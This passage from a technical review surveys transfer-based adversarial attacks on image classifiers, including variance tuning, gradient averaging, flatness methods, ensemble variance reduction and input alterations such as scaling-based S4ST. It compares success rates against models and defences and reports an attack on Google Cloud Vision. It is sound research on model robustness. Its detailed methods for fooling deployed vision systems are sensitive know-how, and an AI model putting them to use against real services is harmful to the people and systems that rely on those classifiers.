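2. Add the variance $V$ from the previous step (zero at the first step).
3. Feed the result into the usual momentum sum and take a sign step.
4. Compute 20 gradients around the image from which the step started, to get $V$ for the next step.

That makes 21 gradients per step and 210 in a ten-step attack, compared with 10 for momentum alone.

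In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues write the formula with the current step's variance. This looks like a detail, but it changes the method. The gradient at the image now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and the attack simply follows the average of the nearby gradients:

$$\text{benchmark:}\quad \nabla J(x_k) + V(x_k) = \bar g(x_k)$$

$$\text{original:}\quad \nabla J(x_k) + V(x_{k-1}) = \nabla J(x_k) - \nabla J(x_{k-1}) + \bar g(x_{k-1})$$

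Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies. The next table follows one pixel value for two steps, leaving out momentum.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average of nearby gradients | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Variance (the difference) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Original: gradient plus previous variance | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Benchmark formula: gradient plus current variance | 0.3 | 0.25 |

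I-FGSM would lower the pixel value twice, the benchmark formula raises it twice, and the original formula lowers it and then raises it. The original formula depends on the variance staying roughly the same from one step to the next. If the gradient at step 2 had been −0.6, the corrected value would have been −0.1, and the pixel would have moved against the average of its neighbourhood.

Wang and He modelled the correction on methods such as SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), which reduce the noise in gradients during training. SVRG takes the difference between two gradients of the same training example at nearby weights, so most of the noise cancels. Variance tuning takes the difference between the gradients at two successive images. If those gradients fluctuate independently, subtracting them adds noise instead of removing it.

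One experiment suggests that this matters. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, ran ten-step untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 on eight other models. Momentum with a plain average of 20 nearby gradients succeeded on 63.7% of images, compared with 48.1% for variance tuning. The plain average also used wider noise, up to 32 levels, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

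### The variance-reduced gradient

Plain gradient averaging is older than variance tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) replaced the gradient in I-FGSM with its average over 20 noisy copies of the image, which they called the variance-reduced gradient. Their noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 levels, and the uniform noise in variance tuning has a standard deviation of about 14, so the two methods sample much the same neighbourhood.

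They reasoned that a network's loss has many small local fluctuations, which differ between networks, on top of a broad shape that accurate networks share. Averaging removes the fluctuations. To test this, they measured the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's on 5,000 images. The averaged gradient was closer to the victim's than the raw one, and it got closer as they averaged more copies.

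They also split the raw gradient of ResNet-34 on one picture into a part along the averaged gradient and a part perpendicular to it. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. On DenseNet-121, only the change along the averaged gradient fooled the model, and even a large change in the perpendicular direction did not change the label.

Unusually, Wu and colleagues gave both attacks equal computation in their main untargeted comparison. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of one level, and the averaged attack took 5 steps of five levels, averaging 20 gradients at each step. The perturbation limit was 15 levels. Over 20 pairs of ImageNet networks, averaging raised the mean untargeted success rate from 47.4% to 71.6%. The larger steps probably don't explain this gain, because the ordinary attack from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 scored 58.7% with five large steps and 62.2% with 100 small ones.

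Momentum and averaging also complement each other. In five-step untargeted attacks between three networks, the mean success rate was 58% with momentum, 70% with averaging, and 81% with both, though the attacks with averaging used 20 times as many gradients here. If both methods removed the same noise, combining them should have helped much less.

### How averaging relates to flatness

The average of the gradients at nearby points is also the gradient of the average loss at those points. An attack that follows it is therefore climbing a smoothed version of the loss:

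$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(x + \xi, y)\right] \approx J(x, y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2_x J(x, y)$$

Here $\xi$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The last term sums the curvature of the loss over all pixel directions. It is strongly negative at a narrow peak and close to zero on a plateau, so smoothing lowers peaks and favours flat regions.

Suppose an image had only one pixel value, and the loss were 10 on a peak two levels wide, 8 on a plateau 40 levels wide, and zero elsewhere. I-FGSM reaches its highest loss on the peak. With noise of up to 24 levels either way, the average loss is about 0.4 at the centre of the peak and 6.7 at the centre of the plateau, so an attack that averages over the noise does best on the plateau.

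In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain why flat regions of the loss surface should help transfer. If the network's weights change slightly, the surface shifts slightly too, so an image on a narrow peak can end up beside it, while an image on a plateau probably stays there. This makes the link between flatness and transfer plausible but does not establish it, because a victim with a different architecture differs from the surrogate by more than a slight change in weights.

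The same argument applies to targeted attacks, with a wide valley in the target label's loss replacing the plateau. A wide valley also leaves room to move the adversarial example deep into the surrogate's region for that label, which helps because the victim model's region can be much smaller.

The usual evidence for flatness, a plot of the loss along random directions from the finished image, is weak. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the few directions in which the loss changes fastest, so the plot can look flat even if a small, well-chosen change would stop the image from being adversarial. Wu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They rotated, blurred and compressed their images and added noise to them, and the images made with averaged gradients remained adversarial more often than ordinary ones, even though the attack had used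 only noise.

### Four later methods

The gradient relevance attack (GRA) mixes the gradient at the image with the average of its neighbours. Zhu, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected that the previous step's variance need not fit the current step. They use the cosine $s$ between the two gradients as a weight:

$$g = s\,\nabla J(x_k) + (1 - s)\,\bar g(x_k)$$

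GRA gives the gradient at the image most of the weight when it agrees with the average gradient of its neighbourhood, because it then needs little correction. If the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.1, the average gets 90% of the weight. GRA computes this average from 20 copies of the image with noise of up to 56 pixel levels, more than twice the range of variance tuning.

It also shrinks the steps of pixels that keep changing direction. Zhu and colleagues found that at the end of a ten-step attack, more than half of the pixel values still reversed direction between steps. Each reversal multiplies that pixel's step by 0.94, so five reversals reduce the step to 73% of its original size.

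Other methods aim for flatness directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises the length of the gradient:

$$\max_{x'}\; J(x', y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2$$

The gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. PGN approximates them with the difference between two ordinary gradients. If the second point lies a short distance $h$ back along the gradient, at $x' - hu$ with $u$ the gradient's direction, the gradient of the whole objective becomes

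$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\right)\nabla J(x') + \frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla J(x' - hu)$$

This is a weighted average of two gradients when $\lambda$ is smaller than $h$. PGN computes it at several random points near the image and averages the results, so it is also an averaging method.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the method of Qin and colleagues, replaces the average over the neighbourhood with the worst case:

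$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{x'} \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x' + n, y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{x'} \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x' + n, t)$$

At each iteration, the attacker first takes eight small steps that undo the attack as far as possible, staying within 16 levels of the current image. The attacker then computes the attack's gradient at that unfavourable point and applies it to the current image.

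MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), combines the two ideas by finding unfavourable neighbourhoods, rather than a single unfavourable point, and averaging within them. It saves computation by reusing the gradients of its outer steps to find these neighbourhoods.

### Untargeted results and their cost

The next table gives untargeted success rates in percent from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, using ten steps and a ResNet-50 surrogate. The gradient counts follow from each method's design and the settings its inventors chose.

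| Method | Gradients per step | Average with the surrogate | Average over the 12 other models | VGG-16 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 1 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 57.9 | 28.1 |
| VT | 21 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.5 |
| RAP | 9 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 87.8 | 53.7 |
| GRA | 21 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 70.9 |
| PGN | 2 per sampled point | 70.6 | 68.2 | 88.7 | 73.6 |
| MEF | about 1 per sampled point | 77.5 | 75.7 | 95.3 | 88.3 |

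Momentum uses much less computation than the other methods, but more would hardly help it, since its untargeted transfer peaks within about ten steps. The number of gradients doesn't fully explain the differences among the other methods either. GRA and variance tuning both use 21 per step, but GRA leads by more than 16 points when the surrogate is excluded. Its wider noise and its use of the current neighbourhood probably both contribute. When Zhu and colleagues ran GRA with only five copies, attacks made on Inception v3 still fooled Inception v4 on 78.1% of images, compared with 76.5% for variance tuning with 20 copies and Nesterov momentum.

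RAP and variance tuning have nearly the same average but do better on different models. RAP is 17 points better than variance tuning on VGG-16, 8 points worse on the vision transformer ViT and 21 points worse on HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image. RAP converges slowly, and Qin and colleagues ran it for 400 steps, so a ten-step test may understate how well it works.

### The comparison with equal numbers of copies

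Input diversity is older than variance tuning. Its standard form uses one resized and padded copy of the image per step, while variance tuning uses 20 noisy ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the two with equal numbers, in untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 on ResNet-50:

| Method | Copies per step | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning | 20 | 68.6 |
| Input diversity | 1 | 65.4 |
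| Input diversity | 20 | 76.5 |

With equal numbers of copies, variance tuning is 8 points worse than the older method, although it looks like an improvement when the two are compared in their standard forms. The benchmark results fit this. Input diversity with one copy and momentum averages 49.6%, just below variance tuning, while a version that averages over several resized copies reaches 68.1%.

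Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method varies the image. Resizing and padding changed the logit of the top label by 0.23 on average, compared with only 0.00009 for adding noise. Increases and decreases can cancel in these averages, so they may understate the effect of noise. The gap also depends on the models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity beat variance tuning by about 7 points on VGG-19 but only 3 on Inception-v3 and 1 on a vision transformer.

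Much of variance tuning's benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over several versions of the image, and adding noise is not the best way to make those versions.

### Chosen labels in long runs

*Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest targeted test of variance tuning. They used the logit loss, 300 steps, momentum and gradient smoothing throughout, and variance tuning used five noisy copies per step. They combined variance tuning with resized and padded copies of the image, and separately with their own method, which renders the image on 3D objects such as a pillow or a book. The table shows targeted success rates in percent, averaged over the seven normally trained victim models.

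| Surrogate | Resizing | Resizing with VT | Rendering | Rendering with VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 68.3 | 76.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 54.6 | 65.3 |
| VGG-16 | 19.1 | 26.6 | 48.5 | 58.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 21.6 | 37.8 |

Variance tuning helped in all eight comparisons, so reducing noise in the gradient helps a chosen label transfer. Adding it to resizing made the attack about six times slower, as expected when each step needs six gradients instead of one. Rendering alone beat resizing with variance tuning on every surrogate and took less than half the time. Using better altered images therefore improves the attack with less computation than variance tuning, as in the untargeted comparison with equal numbers of copies.

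Three of the victims also appear in the benchmark with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which allows a rough comparison of the two goals:

| Victim | Untargeted, MI | Untargeted, VT | Targeted, resizing | Targeted, resizing with VT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 44.5 | 54.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 32.4 | 44.6 |

The untargeted gain is larger on all three, both in percentage points and as a ratio. But the targeted attacks already used input diversity and smoothing, which left less for variance tuning to add, and they averaged 5 copies instead of 20. This evidence suggests that variance tuning helps targeted attacks somewhat less, but these differences in set-up could account for much of the gap.

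With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, variance tuning raises targeted success most on the Inception networks, by 12 to 16 points, but does not raise it on DenseNet-121 (82.9% without variance tuning and 82.5% with it). When Wei and colleagues added enhanced momentum to a similar targeted attack, however, it lowered the success rate on Inception-v3. Variance tuning may remove more of what is specific to the surrogate because it takes gradients in random directions, while enhanced momentum takes them along a single line.

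Even with variance tuning, targeted attacks on defended models still almost always fail. For adversarial examples crafted on ResNet-50, variance tuning raised the targeted success rate on two adversarially trained networks from zero to 0.2% and 1.7%.

Wu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, using cross-entropy, 20 steps, a limit of 20 levels, and two to five surrogates together for each image. Over 11 combinations of surrogates and victim, averaging 20 nearby gradients raised the mean targeted success rate from 17.6% to 38.9%. The gain was almost as large in percentage points as in their untargeted test, and larger as a ratio. Unlike in the untargeted test, however, the averaged attack used 20 times as many gradients as the attack without averaging.

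Their targeted attacks also worked best with very large steps, about 15 levels. With steps of 5 levels, running the attack longer made the results worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Large steps keep moving the image between distant points, which may provide some of the variety that later attacks get by altering the image.

Qin and colleagues tested RAP on targeted attacks of 400 steps, using both cross-entropy and the logit loss. With ResNet-50 as the source model, adding RAP to momentum or to Admix (which mixes other pictures into the image) slightly lowered the targeted success rate at first, then raised it well above the baseline. They suggest that protecting an attack against the worst nearby point wastes effort while the attack is still weak.

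Qin and colleagues switch RAP on only after 100 steps. With eight inner steps, the attack computes about 2,800 gradients per image, compared with 1,800 for the variance-tuned attacks of Byun and colleagues. On Google Cloud Vision, Qin and colleagues report a 22% improvement in targeted attacks over the comparison method.

### Chosen labels in ten steps

Niu and colleagues tested most of these methods in both targeted and untargeted attacks, using the same set-up of ten steps and a limit of 16/255. Their published averages include results on the surrogate, ResNet-50, which badly distort the targeted figures. Momentum averages 10.9% and PGN 6.8% in targeted attacks, but momentum's figure comes almost entirely from ResNet-50. The next table separates the surrogate from the eight other models, five normally trained and three adversarially trained. GGS is Niu and colleagues' own method, Gradient-Guided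 Sampling.

| Method | Untargeted, other models | Targeted, other models | Targeted, ResNet-50 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 28.6 | 0.03 | 98.1 |
| VT | 48.1 | 0.5 | 96.6 |
| RAP | 46.1 | 0.1 | 26.4 |
| GRA | 70.5 | 1.2 | 67.7 |
| PGN | 73.8 | 1.5 | 49.5 |
| GGS | 79.9 | 8.5 | 90.7 |

PGN raises the untargeted success rate by 45 points but the targeted rate by less than 2. Targeted rates are so low that even small gains produce very large ratios.

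These figures are weak evidence of what PGN and RAP could achieve, because the attack stops while they are still moving towards the chosen label. The last column shows that after ten steps, PGN has reached the label on its own surrogate for only half of the images, and RAP for about a quarter. In the version that Qin and colleagues recommend, RAP wouldn't have started by step ten. Variance tuning does reach the label on the surrogate, but it transfers poorly, as do other targeted attacks that don't use input diversity.

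Niu and colleagues interpret the differences as a conflict between potency and generality. In their account, momentum favours potency because it reaches a high loss on a narrow peak that other models don't share, while random sampling favours generality because it finds a flat region with a lower loss. In their plots, PGN has a flatter surface than plain averaging but a lower maximum. An adversarial image needs both potency and generality, since a flat region doesn't help if the loss there is too low to change the label.

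GGS tries to get both by sampling ahead of the image instead of all around it:

$$\hat x_i = x + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is random noise of up to 32 levels, $\tilde g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gradient at each sample determines the direction in which every pixel of the next sample moves, with the distance set by the random noise. After 20 samples, the attack adds the average gradient to the momentum sum and takes an ordinary step.

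Niu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the samples, each using 20 gradients per step. In untargeted attacks from ResNet-50, random directions gave an average success rate of 63.7% on the other models. Following the sum of all the gradients sampled so far lowered this to 58.8%, and following only the last gradient raised it to 79.9%. They found that the sum soon settles on one direction, after which the samples all give similar gradients.

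This fits the targeted results for momentum attacks, where looking ahead along the last gradient also worked better than along the accumulated sum.

GGS's targeted success rate is more than five times that of PGN. Niu and colleagues' argument is reasonable, because a targeted attack has to move the logits further, so potency should matter more. Speed is a simpler explanation, since GGS takes gradients from points well ahead of the image and reached the chosen label on the surrogate for 90.7% of images. A run of 300 steps would show whether GGS keeps its lead once PGN has had time to reach the chosen label.

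GGS also works much better when used with altered images. Combining it with scaled copies of the image raised the published average success rate for ten-step targeted attacks from 11.1% to 28.4%. That average includes the surrogate, but even if the combination succeeded on every image there, it must on average have produced the chosen label for at least 19% of images on the other models.

### Variance between surrogates

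Gradients also vary from one surrogate to another. An attack on several surrogates normally follows their average, but the gradient of a single network can dominate that average at some pixels. SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) applies the idea of SVRG to this problem. It first computes the average gradient $\bar g(x)$ over all the surrogates at the current image. It then takes a series of inner steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate $k$, and corrects that surrogate's gradient:

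$$g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \nabla J_k(x) + \bar g(x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the image after the inner steps taken so far. The formula has the same form as the original variance tuning, but it averages over models instead of noisy copies.

Suppose four surrogates have gradients of 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at one pixel value, which average 0.2. An inner step then draws the first surrogate, whose gradient has fallen to 0.7. The corrected gradient is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.1. The correction replaces this surrogate's unusually large gradient with the average plus the change in its gradient since the average was computed.

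Wang and colleagues tested SVRE in targeted and untargeted attacks, using ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. The next table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of a plain ensemble.

| Goal and models | Plain ensemble | SVRE |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, all 13 models | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Untargeted, without the four surrogates | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| Targeted, all 13 models | 26.2 | 9.6 |
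| Targeted, without the four surrogates | 0.3 | 3.9 |

For untargeted attacks, the correction makes no real difference. For targeted attacks, SVRE looks far worse than the plain ensemble on the published average, but nearly all of the plain ensemble's 26.2% comes from three of its own surrogates. SVRE does better on the nine models that the attacker did not use.

About half of that lead comes from SVRE's result on NRP, a defence that cleans the image before classification. SVRE reached the chosen label on 18.1% of images there, which is odd because it reached only 9.2% on the undefended ResNet-50 that supplied gradients. Excluding NRP, SVRE's average falls to about 2%, still above the plain ensemble's 0.3%.

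Both attacks also perform suspiciously badly. After 300 steps, SVRE reaches the chosen label on its own surrogates only 9% to 50% of the time, when it should do so far more often. The plain ensemble transfers worse than the benchmark's single-surrogate attack with the logit loss, which averages 11.2% on models other than its surrogate, even though other studies found that using several surrogates greatly improves targeted transfer. The benchmark builds its ensemble attacks on momentum, which does little to help an attack reach a chosen label without input diversity. This may explain the plain ensemble's low rate. These results are too weak to show whether reducing the variance between surrogates helps targeted attacks.

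## Do altered images or an altered backward pass help targeted attacks more?

Resizing an image or rendering it on a 3D object helps targeted attacks much more than adding noise, which variance tuning relies on. In one test, altering the image raised the average targeted success rate from 0.8% to 83.0%. The attacker can also alter the backward pass, the computation that carries the gradient from the loss back to the pixels. This clearly improves untargeted attacks. There is much less evidence for targeted attacks, but it suggests that altering the backward pass helps much less than the best image alterations, though perhaps no less than the simplest ones.

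### Why a changed copy gives a changed gradient

Let $T$ be the alteration, so that the network sees $T(x)$ instead of $x$. The attacker still has to change $x$, and the chain rule gives the gradient for it:

$$\nabla_x J(T(x), t) = \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u J(u, t)\Big|_{u = T(x)}$$

The network's own gradient, on the right, is now computed at a different input, and the first factor maps it back to the original pixels. With added noise, this factor leaves the gradient unchanged, so only the input differs. If $T$ replaces the right half of the picture with grey, the factor sets the gradient to zero there. If $T$ doubles the picture's width and height by repeating pixels, the factor sums four gradient entries for each original pixel, so very fine patterns partly cancel.

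Most attacks draw a new random alteration at every step. Combined with momentum, this makes the attack roughly follow the average gradient over many alterations, even though each step computes only one gradient.

### Resizing, smoothing and rendering

Input diversity applies random resizing and padding with a set probability at each step. A variant called resized input diversity applies them at every step and then shrinks the result back to the original size.

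Gradient smoothing assumes that when the picture shifts, the network's gradient shifts with it. Averaging the gradients of shifted copies is then the same as blurring the gradient of the unshifted picture, so the method needs only one gradient. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that smoothing hardly changed momentum's average untargeted success rate (38.8% against 38.3%), but its effect varied widely between victims. Smoothing raised success against the DiffPure defence from 13.3% to 32.3% and lowered it on the Swin transformer from 28.1% to 19.0%.

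The object-based method of Byun and colleagues alters the image much more. At each step, it does the following:

1. It picks a 3D model of a package, a pillow or a book, colours it at random and pastes the adversarial image onto its surface.
2. It draws a random camera position and random lighting.
3. It renders the object in front of a random background and gives the result to the surrogate.

The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through it to the flat image. The reasoning is that people still recognise a picture printed on a cushion, so an image that really looks like the chosen class to the network should still look like it after rendering.

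In the tests with variance tuning, rendering beat resizing by a wide margin on every surrogate. The choice of object also matters. In attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50, a pillow alone gave a success rate of 68.6% and a ball 36.7%. Byun and colleagues compared the objects by their success on the victim models, which a real attacker could not do.

### Crops, blocks and borrowed features

Wei and colleagues based self-universality on the observation that perturbations which transfer well also tend to work when added to other pictures. To get this property from a single picture, the attack cuts out a random patch covering 10% of the area, enlarges it to full size and adds the whole perturbation to it. The perturbation has to produce the chosen label on both the original picture and the enlarged patch. Another loss term rewards similar middle-layer features in the two versions.

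The feature term contributes most of the gain. With cross-entropy, the targeted success rate averaged over four surrogates was 9.8% without the method, 10.9% with the crops alone, and 15.6% with both the crops and the feature term. Self-universality is therefore at least as much a new loss as a new way to alter the image. It also needs many steps to outperform the ordinary attack. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it succeeded on 2.6% of images after 20 steps, compared with 12.9% for the ordinary attack. After 300 steps, it succeeded on 39.4%, compared with 18.4%.

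*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the opposite. At each step, it divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine, and makes a copy of the image for each one, keeping only that block and filling the rest with the average colour. It then aims all nine copies and the full image at the same label, so a small part of the perturbation has to work with almost no background.

Their explanation is that different networks use different regions of an image to recognize the chosen class. They computed attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a label, for images built on VGG-16. Under the ordinary attack, VGG-16's region for the chosen label covered 38% of ResNet-50's. With the blocks, it covered 65%. This version of the attack spreads features of the class across the image to make it more likely that some fall in the regions the victim network uses. Better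 coverage could also be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause, since a network that recognizes the chosen class in the image will have a clearer region for it.

The next table gives targeted success rates in percent after 200 steps, averaged over four victim models. All the attacks also use momentum, smoothing and input diversity.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | With blocks | VGG-16 surrogate | With blocks |
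|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Logit loss | 38.6 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| Clean feature mixup | 60.9 | 69.8 | 17.7 | 26.1 |

The blocks help every attack, but each step now processes ten images instead of one. Without a comparison using equal compute, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the blocks themselves.

Clean feature mixup (CFM), in the last row, makes its change inside the surrogate. After certain layers, it randomly mixes the features of the adversarial image with those of unaltered pictures from the same batch. The perturbation has to get the image classified as the chosen class despite the features of other pictures, so weak evidence for that class is no longer enough. On both surrogates, CFM without the blocks has a much higher success rate than the logit loss with them.

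Wang and colleagues found much the same order for these methods in their targeted tests. The averages over the 12 models other than the surrogate are 36.4% for the blocks, 32.4% for CFM, 15.4% for object-based inputs and 3.4% for self-universality.

### What the usual explanations predict

The designers of these attacks mostly relied on intuition or success rates against the victims. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues tried to predict from the surrogate alone which alterations would help targeted attacks. Their baseline combines momentum, smoothing and the margin-corrected cross-entropy loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached the chosen label on only 0.8% of images on average, even after 900 steps. The other specialised losses they tried also failed unless the attack altered the image. This agrees with the earlier one-at-a-time test, in which only input diversity gave substantial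 targeted transfer.

They then tested three common explanations of why alterations help, using 12 attacks with 40 settings in all:

- **Diversity:** the alteration should vary the input a lot. They measured this by the surrogate's average loss on 50,000 altered photographs.
- **Attention shift:** the alteration should move the region that the network relies on. They measured the overlap between attention maps before and after the alteration.
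- **Gradient size:** larger gradients should make the attack more effective.

For each setting, they compared these measures with the average rise in the probability that the victim models gave the chosen label. Diversity and attention shift, like gradient size, often rose with transfer among the settings of one method but were only weakly correlated with it across methods. The measures may help tune a method but are of little use for choosing one.

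More diversity can weaken a targeted attack. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the enlarged crops with random noise, which differs from the picture far more than any crop does. The targeted success rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 fell from 39.4% to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% for the attack with no second image.

### Self-alignment

Liu, Peng and colleagues propose a different criterion, based on how networks group images. For each of 1,000 images, they found the 100 nearest neighbours according to a network's features. The alignment of two networks is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common.

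| Features compared | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Surrogate and victims, both on the original images | 0.42 |
| Victims on the original images and on the adversarial images | 0.32 |
| Surrogate and victims, both on the adversarial images | 0.12 |
| Surrogate on the original images and on the adversarial images | 0.10 |

Two unrelated groupings would overlap by about 0.10 by chance, since 100 is about a tenth of the 999 candidates. So the baseline attack completely regroups the images in the surrogate model, presumably by their chosen labels, while the victim models still group them mostly by what they show.

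An alteration has high self-alignment if applying it to these overfitted images brings the surrogate's features back towards those of the original images. Such an alteration undoes the perturbation that works only on the surrogate. An attack that has to succeed despite the alteration must find a different perturbation, which is more likely to work on other models. Self-alignment can be computed without access to the victims, and it closely followed the alignment with real victims.

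Scaling had the highest self-alignment of 12 basic alterations, over the widest range of strengths. As this predicted, random scaling alone had a higher average targeted success rate in full attacks (58.0%) than shearing, which slants the image (48.8%), or changes of perspective (48.4%).

This also suggests that earlier attacks used input diversity at settings that were too mild. With its usual settings, input diversity averaged 22.4%, and the resized variant averaged 27.3%. Stronger settings raised these to 36.6% and 41.7%, and combining enlargement with reduction gave 56.8%. Early designers kept alterations mild so that the surrogate's loss would hardly change.

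Wei and colleagues suggest that mild alterations might suit untargeted attacks better because, without a chosen label, strongly varied inputs make the gradient's direction fluctuate, whereas in a targeted attack every step aims at the same label. This may apply mainly to attacks that use one altered copy per step. In the benchmark, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image averaged 74.0% on untargeted attacks, compared with 49.6% for input diversity. Recent attacks of this kind average the gradients of many copies, which steadies the direction.

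### How S4ST works and how well

At each step, S4ST divides the image into six blocks and, with a probability of 0.9, scales each block by a random factor between 1/1.7 and 1.7. It pads the edges of shrunken blocks with zeros, and enlarges a block by cropping a patch and stretching it to fill the block, so the network never processes a larger image. It also applies one random change to the whole image, either a flip or a shift in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.

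Liu, Peng and colleagues chose the additions using a second measure, self-transferability, which is how well a finished adversarial image keeps its chosen label on the surrogate after a further alteration. If attacks that survive one alteration also tend to survive another, the two alterations are largely redundant. Geometric alterations such as scaling and rotation overlapped heavily with each other but had little in common with colour changes, so colour changes added more. They also used this measure to set the method's strength, running 100 trials on 50 images in a little over two hours on one graphics card.

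The table gives average targeted success rates, in percent, on seven convolutional networks and seven transformers. The attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and run for 900 steps. H-Aug, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, combines random alterations that shift the network's attention.

| Alteration | All 14 victims | Convolutional | Transformers | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
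| None | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.24 |
| Input diversity | 22.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 | 1.44 |
| Object-based inputs | 58.1 | 73.7 | 42.5 | 5.11 |
| H-Aug | 68.8 | 81.9 | 55.7 | 5.64 |
| S4ST | 83.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 | 1.45 |

Scaling alone accounts for 58.2 of the 83.0 points. Adding only the flips and colour changes gives 76.8%, and adding only the blocks gives 74.3%. The perturbations all have nearly the same overall length, so S4ST's advantage does not come from changing the image more. Averaging the gradients of ten altered copies per step raised its rate on transformers further, to 83.7%.

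The paper also measured how often the same targeted images produced the chosen label, and how often they caused any error, on ten networks trained to be more robust. Without alterations, the images produced the chosen label 3.8% of the time and some error 35.3% of the time. With S4ST, these rates were 46.1% and 69.7%. The rate for the chosen label rose about twelvefold while the rate of any error only doubled, and this time the chosen label also gained more in percentage points (42 against 34). Altering the image therefore causes more errors and also directs many of them to the chosen label. An attack built to cause any error might have raised the overall error rate more.

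### Why scaling works best

Objects appear at many sizes in photographs, so a network has to learn to recognise them at different scales. Standard training reinforces this by enlarging a random crop of each picture. Almost every vision model therefore tolerates scaling, whatever its design, and a perturbation that still works after scaling relies on something the models share.

Liu, Peng and colleagues tested this with three versions of ResNet-50, one trained with the usual random crops, one with milder crops and one with none. When used as surrogates, the versions trained with less cropping produced adversarial images that transferred less well, and they were harder to fool as victims. Scaling-based attacks still transferred better than other attacks when the surrogate was trained without random crops, so variety in the photographs themselves must also contribute.

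The version without crops was also a worse classifier, with 69.0% ImageNet accuracy compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Some of its weakness as a surrogate may come from generally poorer features rather than specifically from the missing crops.

### Ten steps that nearly erase the choice of loss

If altered images matter so much, the choice of loss may matter less than the gap between cross-entropy and the logit loss suggested. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, provide an interesting test. They first run an ordinary targeted attack for 160 steps, with momentum, smoothing and input diversity, and then fine-tune the result for ten steps using a middle layer of the surrogate:

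1. They estimate how much each feature in that layer supports the chosen label, by averaging the gradient of the label's logit over randomly masked copies of the adversarial image.
2. They do the same for the true label on the original picture and subtract a fifth of the result.
3. They change the image to strengthen the features that score high and weaken those that score low.
4. After a short warm-up, they average the successive images, with more weight on later ones, instead of keeping only the last.

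The averaging helps because the fine-tuned image tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, and the average lies nearer the centre. The table gives targeted success rates in percent. Attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps.

| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, fine-tuned | Logit loss | Logit loss, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 11.3 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 53.2 |
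| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 30.5 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.9 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 15.5 |

In the first row, the gap between the losses shrinks from 26 points to 3. An earlier version of fine-tuning that keeps only the last image brings cross-entropy to 34.8%, so averaging and the other refinements add the remaining 15 or so points.

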